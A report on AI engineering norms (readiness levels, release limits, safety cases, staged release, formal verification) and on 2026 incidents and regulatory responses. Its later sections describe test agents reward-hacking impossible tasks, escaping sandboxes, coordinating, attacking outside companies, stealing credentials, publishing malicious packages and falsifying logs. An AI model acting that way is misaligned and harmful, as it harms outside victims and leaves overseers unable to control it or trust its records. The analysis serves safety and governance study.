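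NASA devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to stop mission planners from relying on equipment that worked only in a laboratory. Lavin and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning in *Nature Communications* in 2022, with ten levels from first principles (level 0) to deployment (level 9). A team must pass a review to move up a level, and each review adds to a written record of the system's data, tests and known limits. If later work exposes a problem, the team goes back to an earlier level. For example, an AI agent that handles refunds for an airline would be a research demonstration until it worked on the airline's real requests. Staff outside the research team would take part in later reviews.

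The US General Accounting Office found in 1999 that military programmes that began with immature technology tended to run late and over budget, which supports the general idea of readiness levels. Critics of applying them to AI can fairly point out that readiness depends on the task. A language model may be fully ready to summarise complaints but far from ready to pay refunds, and its level may drop when the provider updates it.

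### Release or hold?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum levels of consistency and safety, rising with autonomy, before it moves an agent from a closed trial into service. They give no numbers, since those depend on the use. The airline might set these limits before it sees any results:

| Measure | Limit if staff approve every decision | Limit if the agent pays up to $200 alone | Limit if the agent pays any amount alone | Test result |
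|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10% | 3% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Wrong decisions on unusual fares | 25% | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| Requests decided differently across five runs | 20% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Accuracy lost when customers reword a request | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| Serious breaches, with 95% confidence | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None in 3,000 requests, so below 1 in 1,000 |

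A serious breach means paying a stranger or revealing another passenger's details. The agent meets every limit for making payments of up to $200 on its own except the one for unusual fares, where it got 33 of 300 cases wrong. The airline therefore delays the unattended version and starts with staff approving every decision, while the vendor adds a rule that sends unusual fares to a person.

The airline then retests the agent on 3,000 new requests, because the vendor has seen the old ones. The agent sends 291 of the 300 unusual fares to staff and gets one of the other nine wrong. It also stays within the remaining limits, so the airline lets it pay refunds of up to $200.

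A single measure would have been easy to satisfy. For example, an agent that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent, would be unaffected by rewording, and would never send money to a stranger. The evidence that such limits work comes from industries like aviation, not from AI agents, and the exact numbers are always somewhat arbitrary. Rabanser and colleagues worry that a company could use good scores to justify a premature release. They consider good scores necessary for release, alongside human oversight and monitoring.

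### Making the case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a table of limits, it has to explain why the test requests resemble next month's requests and what happens if the tests missed something. Britain required a safety case for every offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

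A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The airline might claim that letting the agent pay refunds of up to $200 can't cost more than $10,000 in a day. The airline could argue that a separate program stops all payments at that total, that the agent has no access to that program, and that testers tried and failed to get around it. This argument would hold even if the agent performed much worse than it did in tests. A second claim, that few customers will lose refunds they are owed, has to rely on the agent's test results.

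Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers of advanced AI could make four kinds of argument that a system is safe: it is unable to cause a disaster, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, which they call a reliability case, before giving an AI system more autonomy. It states the system's function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests, monitoring and limits. If the vendor switches to a newer language model, the old evidence is no longer valid and the airline has to retest whatever the change could affect.

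Britain's offshore safety record is weak evidence for safety cases. The industry has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but such disasters are rare and much else changed. Leveson objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to pay an independent team to argue that the system is unsafe.

### Staged release and incident reports

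In a staged release, a developer gives a system to more people, or lets it do more, only after watching it at the previous stage. Pan and colleagues propose starting with tasks that a person confirms and keeping irreversible actions locked until the controls have proved reliable in real use. The airline might next let the agent handle 5% of requests alone, then 25%, then all of them, and go back a stage if it exceeds an error budget like those Google uses for its online services.

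At 5%, the agent handles 1,000 requests a month, so it would take three months without a serious breach to match the evidence from the 3,000 test requests. The language model may change before then. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as thousands of agents needing help in the same storm. Staff who approve hundreds of good decisions in a row may also stop reading them. The airline could include some deliberately wrong decisions and count how many the staff catch.

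In the best-known early example of staged release in AI, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 to watch for misuse rather than to test reliability. It reported no strong evidence of misuse, but by August two researchers at Brown University had built their own version of the largest model. One developer's caution does little to limit misuse when others can copy the system, but it still protects that developer's own customers from unreliable behaviour.

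Once the agent is in service, the airline needs to record what goes wrong and share it with others who use the same model. Pan and colleagues stress that a count of incidents means little without a measure of use. They cite California road tests between December 2017 and November 2019, in which Waymo's self-driving cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile driven was seven times as high.

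Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2%, but its monthly figures varied so much that the fall could have been chance. The data also leave out dangerous moments when nobody took over, which is a serious gap.

Public collections of AI incidents can help engineers recognise kinds of failure, but they can't provide failure rates because they rarely include the total number of requests handled. If the refund agent makes 12 wrong payments in 1,000 requests in January and 30 in 5,000 in April, its error rate halves, from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the number of errors rises. Companies may also be reluctant to report mistakes that could lead to lawsuits, which is why aviation made its reports confidential.

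### Guaranteed-safe AI

The norms described so far leave some chance that an agent will do something nobody tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing testing with mathematical guarantees where possible. It is the most demanding proposal for AI engineering, and is close to what Russell means by AI that is safe by construction.

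The programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI's actions will satisfy the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit. People can check the proof without understanding the AI.

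The airline could do part of this today. It might specify that total refunds on a booking never exceed what the customer paid. Suppose a customer who paid $300 sends two messages at once. Two copies of the agent check the account, see that nobody has paid a refund yet, and each pay $300. Thousands of tests might never hit that timing, but a proof about the payment program would cover every possible order of events.

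Proofs of this kind work for ordinary software. In 2011 Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a mathematical proof that its central parts were correct. After six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the proven parts produced wrong code, though they did find errors in parts the proof didn't cover.

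Neural networks are much harder to verify formally. Mohseni and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that the time required by every known general method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI would partly avoid this difficulty by leaving the network unverified and proving properties only of the actions it proposes. They also hope that AI will write most of the proofs.

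The doubts about the world model and the specification are more serious. A proof about refunds needs a model of a database, which the airline has. A proof that the agent never misleads a grieving customer would need a model of how people understand language, and a definition of "mislead" that a computer can apply. A proof that an AI will not help someone make a weapon would need a model of much of biology and human behaviour. Nobody knows how to build such models accurately enough, and a proof based on a poor model could create too much confidence. The method is therefore most convincing for narrow controls around an AI system and least convincing for the open-ended dangers that motivated the programme.

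### Objections to norms in general

Any of these norms can be followed on paper without making a system safer. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left about 40% of the listed hazards open, and the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe anyway. A company under pressure to release an AI agent could fill in a hazard table just as carelessly.

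But forms can also change what people do. Weidinger and colleagues report that giving separate results for different groups of people became more common in machine learning after model cards, a standard template for describing a model, included a space for them. The space probably helped because readers could see when a developer had left it empty. By contrast, few people outside the Nimrod project could notice that many of the aircraft's hazards had been left open.

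Norms can favour large firms because much of the cost of meeting them is the same whatever a company's size. If a full set of tests and documents costs $500,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers spends $500 per customer, while a new rival with five customers spends $100,000 per customer. The rival may have the more reliable agent but be unable to afford the tests that would prove it. Wohnig and colleagues would charge entrants only for computing, and public test sets would also help. If requirements rise with autonomy, a small vendor can start by selling an agent that staff supervise and pay for stricter tests later. Dropping the tests wouldn't necessarily help small firms, because customers who can't judge reliability are likely to choose a well-known vendor.

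The hardest objection to answer is that a standard may come before anyone knows what works. In the 1850s the US Treasury had Evans safety guards put on hundreds of steamboats, whose engineers later threw them away. If regulators had made Varshney's 2016 advice law and required interpretable models for all important decisions, they would have kept large language models out of medicine and finance. Some people would welcome that, but the regulators would have decided years before anyone could weigh the benefits.

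Regulators can avoid some of this by specifying results instead of methods. For example, they might set a maximum rate of wrong refunds and leave the agent's design to the vendor. But they then need a valid way to measure the result, and Weidinger and colleagues say none exists yet for many aspects of real-world safety. Refunds are one of the easier cases, because the airline can eventually find out what it owed each customer.

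## Have developers and governments adopted such norms?

Developers adopted several of these norms in the summer of 2026, mostly in a hurry, after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Some governments had already passed laws. A rule constrains a developer most when somebody outside the company checks compliance, the rule sets a threshold in advance, and the company can't waive the consequence of crossing it. Very few rules for AI have all three features so far.

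### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working alone and offline found ways to message one another and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack.

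OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the hidden text without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it. They attacked a company to get round this check, which OpenAI's version of the program did not make.

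OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to review the records of its own tests, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had got into real systems, and it later added a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a testing partner had accidentally left the internet connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

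### How much of this was bad engineering?

ExploitGym contained 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They made up 22% of the test and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so nobody could have removed every broken task in advance. But these unsolved tasks would have been a good place to start looking for broken ones.

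OpenAI also had warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the leaders who handled the outage didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

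Anthropic's failure was simpler. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When the partner misconfigured it, nothing else stopped the models.

Misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that reading. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

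Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. So a clear statement of what was off limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 needed better training or a barrier that worked regardless of what it believed.

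Ordinary faults in training may also help to produce this kind of behaviour. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. Anthropic was testing its own methods, and only in simulation, and it doesn't think cheating is the only cause. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to treat quality control in training as safety work. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, Anthropic had found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using, from broken tasks to rewards for cheating. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some others, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms.

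### Pauses, repairs and a cancelled release

OpenAI had already restricted one model before it knew about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its existing tests had not caught. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model behind the attack.

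OpenAI then made a wider pause, stopping some training for two weeks. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for tightening safeguards: the July attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's own policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

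One of the new rules is much more specific than the pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a flagged process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm. The rule would have stopped the ExploitGym run of 27 June unless somebody could show that the alert was mistaken. As with Google's error budget, the decision to stop is no longer left to busy people who would rather carry on.

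In September, two months after OpenAI had begun its repairs, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, which they did through previously unknown software flaws and more configuration errors. OpenAI says it fixed the problems they found, and that they found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

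Three weeks later, METR and Redwood said that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

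OpenAI also said in September that safety cases, the structured arguments that Britain requires for offshore oil platforms, should come before frontier training continues. This would extend safety cases from products in use to products in development, which makes sense after an attack that happened during a test. Leveson's objection that safety cases invite one-sided evidence would be especially serious if the company that wanted to train the model also judged the argument.

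The most expensive decision may have been to hold back a product. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rabanser and colleagues had recommended using test results this way. But OpenAI ran the tests and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival's model, or OpenAI's next one, would be held to the same standard.

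Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It now requires partners who test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to check that the test environment is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it while it works. These measures are familiar to engineers in older fields. The checks on sealing and solvability address faults that contributed directly to the incidents.

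Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in April, before the July incidents, when the company decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features, as Microsoft's Windows programmers had in 2002, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially outside evaluations, where the incidents happened.

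### A pledge withdrawn

These pauses look odd because in February Anthropic had retreated from an earlier commitment to pause, as the race models predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic dates to September 2023, had included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor reported that the new version no longer promises a pause when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

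The policy relies mainly on publication in place of the pledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, alignment, government policy and the prevention of dangerous uses. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page August edition, which revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

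The report also disclosed an embarrassing lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and without a duty to report, outsiders might never have learned of it. But it published only after the lapse was over, and someone regularly testing whether the filters were on could have ended it in the first week.

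The old pledge had a consequence, but Anthropic decided when it applied. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes more but commits to less. It then paused some of its work in the summer anyway, so it acted more cautiously than it had promised to. OpenAI's commitment has the same weakness as Anthropic's old pledge. OpenAI says it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping", whenever it finds that going ahead would be unacceptably risky, but only OpenAI can make that finding. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests that it doesn't think promises by single companies are enough.

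### What outsiders get to see

Customers and regulators still learn much more about what models can do than about how safely they behave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks is patchy. Developers do describe many safety tests in the documents that accompany a new model, but each company largely chooses its own tests, so buyers can't compare models' safety the way they can compare capability scores on a leaderboard.

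Outside testers could fill the gap if they had time. In late July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often have to share a single connection with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests. Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a harder version of one cyber benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

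The access is also voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. METR's report on the July attack partly supports him. The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and their admission was unusually candid. Inspectors whom companies couldn't turn away wouldn't have to consider the risk of losing access.

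### Laws and an accord

The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties of the rules that bind developers. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

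California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

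A Californian developer has a reason to promise little in its framework, because the state enforces what the developer writes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian act and the EU's code of practice. It kept its fuller policy, which includes practices the law does not require, as a separate document. Anthropic also has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation probably limits how much of either company's policy a state could enforce.

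The July attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model during a test, also exposed a gap in what the rules cover. European law applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might evade human oversight. Under the Californian act, an incident without injury or catastrophe counts as critical only if the model deceived its developer to escape its controls and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued after the attack that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests.

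Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028, and developers are likely to replace their present models several times before then. California's auditor registry could help settle who is qualified to do such work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a September 2026 White House accord. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little more than bad publicity.

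| Measure | Outside checker | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule on alerts | None | An alert that staff can't clear in 30 minutes | The process stops |
| OpenAI's training pauses | None with a say over the restart | OpenAI's judgment | Training stops until OpenAI is satisfied |
| Anthropic's conditions for test partners | Anthropic, for its partners | A sealed environment and solvable tasks | No access to unreleased models without safeguards |
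| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Readers of its published reports | Anthropic's judgment | Mainly publicity |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The model's size, with no numerical limit on risk | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's act | State officials | Mainly the company's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | An auditor | General duties, such as internal controls | None in law |

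The European act comes closest to having all the features, but its numerical threshold determines which models the act covers. Unlike aviation's billion-hour target, the threshold doesn't limit how often a model may fail or how much harm it may do.

### Did the incidents work as accidents did in older fields?

In some ways OpenAI and Anthropic acted faster than older industries. They changed their practices within weeks, while American steamboats carried high-pressure boilers for 36 years before Congress passed an effective law. They also shared information quickly, unlike the airline that kept a warning to itself before the Virginia crash of 1974. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic later used details from OpenAI to build simulations of the attack.

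But that search also showed that the companies badly needed someone to make them look. Casar's office complained that an April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, but the January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed it. The company found it only while gathering records for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

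The investigation of the July attack was far narrower than an air accident inquiry. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, and excluded the training that may have produced the behaviour and the repairs meant to prevent a recurrence. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. The records were also less reliable than flight recorders usually are, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those that METR evaluated.

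METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic is a step in that direction, since it lasts at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at LessWrong, an online forum, went further and asked for the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, and for a law to compel companies that refused.

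The failures could give some comfort to people who expect AI to develop like other technologies. They came early, killed nobody and led to repairs, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences to improve. But they happened inside the laboratories, where slow adoption by careful customers gives no protection. One of the investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get. Whether that is right depends on how quickly models improve compared with the defences, which have needed repeated repair so far. Since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number partly reflects how hard the company has been looking, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents the company ran.

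The clearest difference from aviation is who decides when it is safe to continue. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and American airlines could not fly passengers in it for 20 months, until the government was satisfied with the repairs. OpenAI itself decided to restart training after 11 days.
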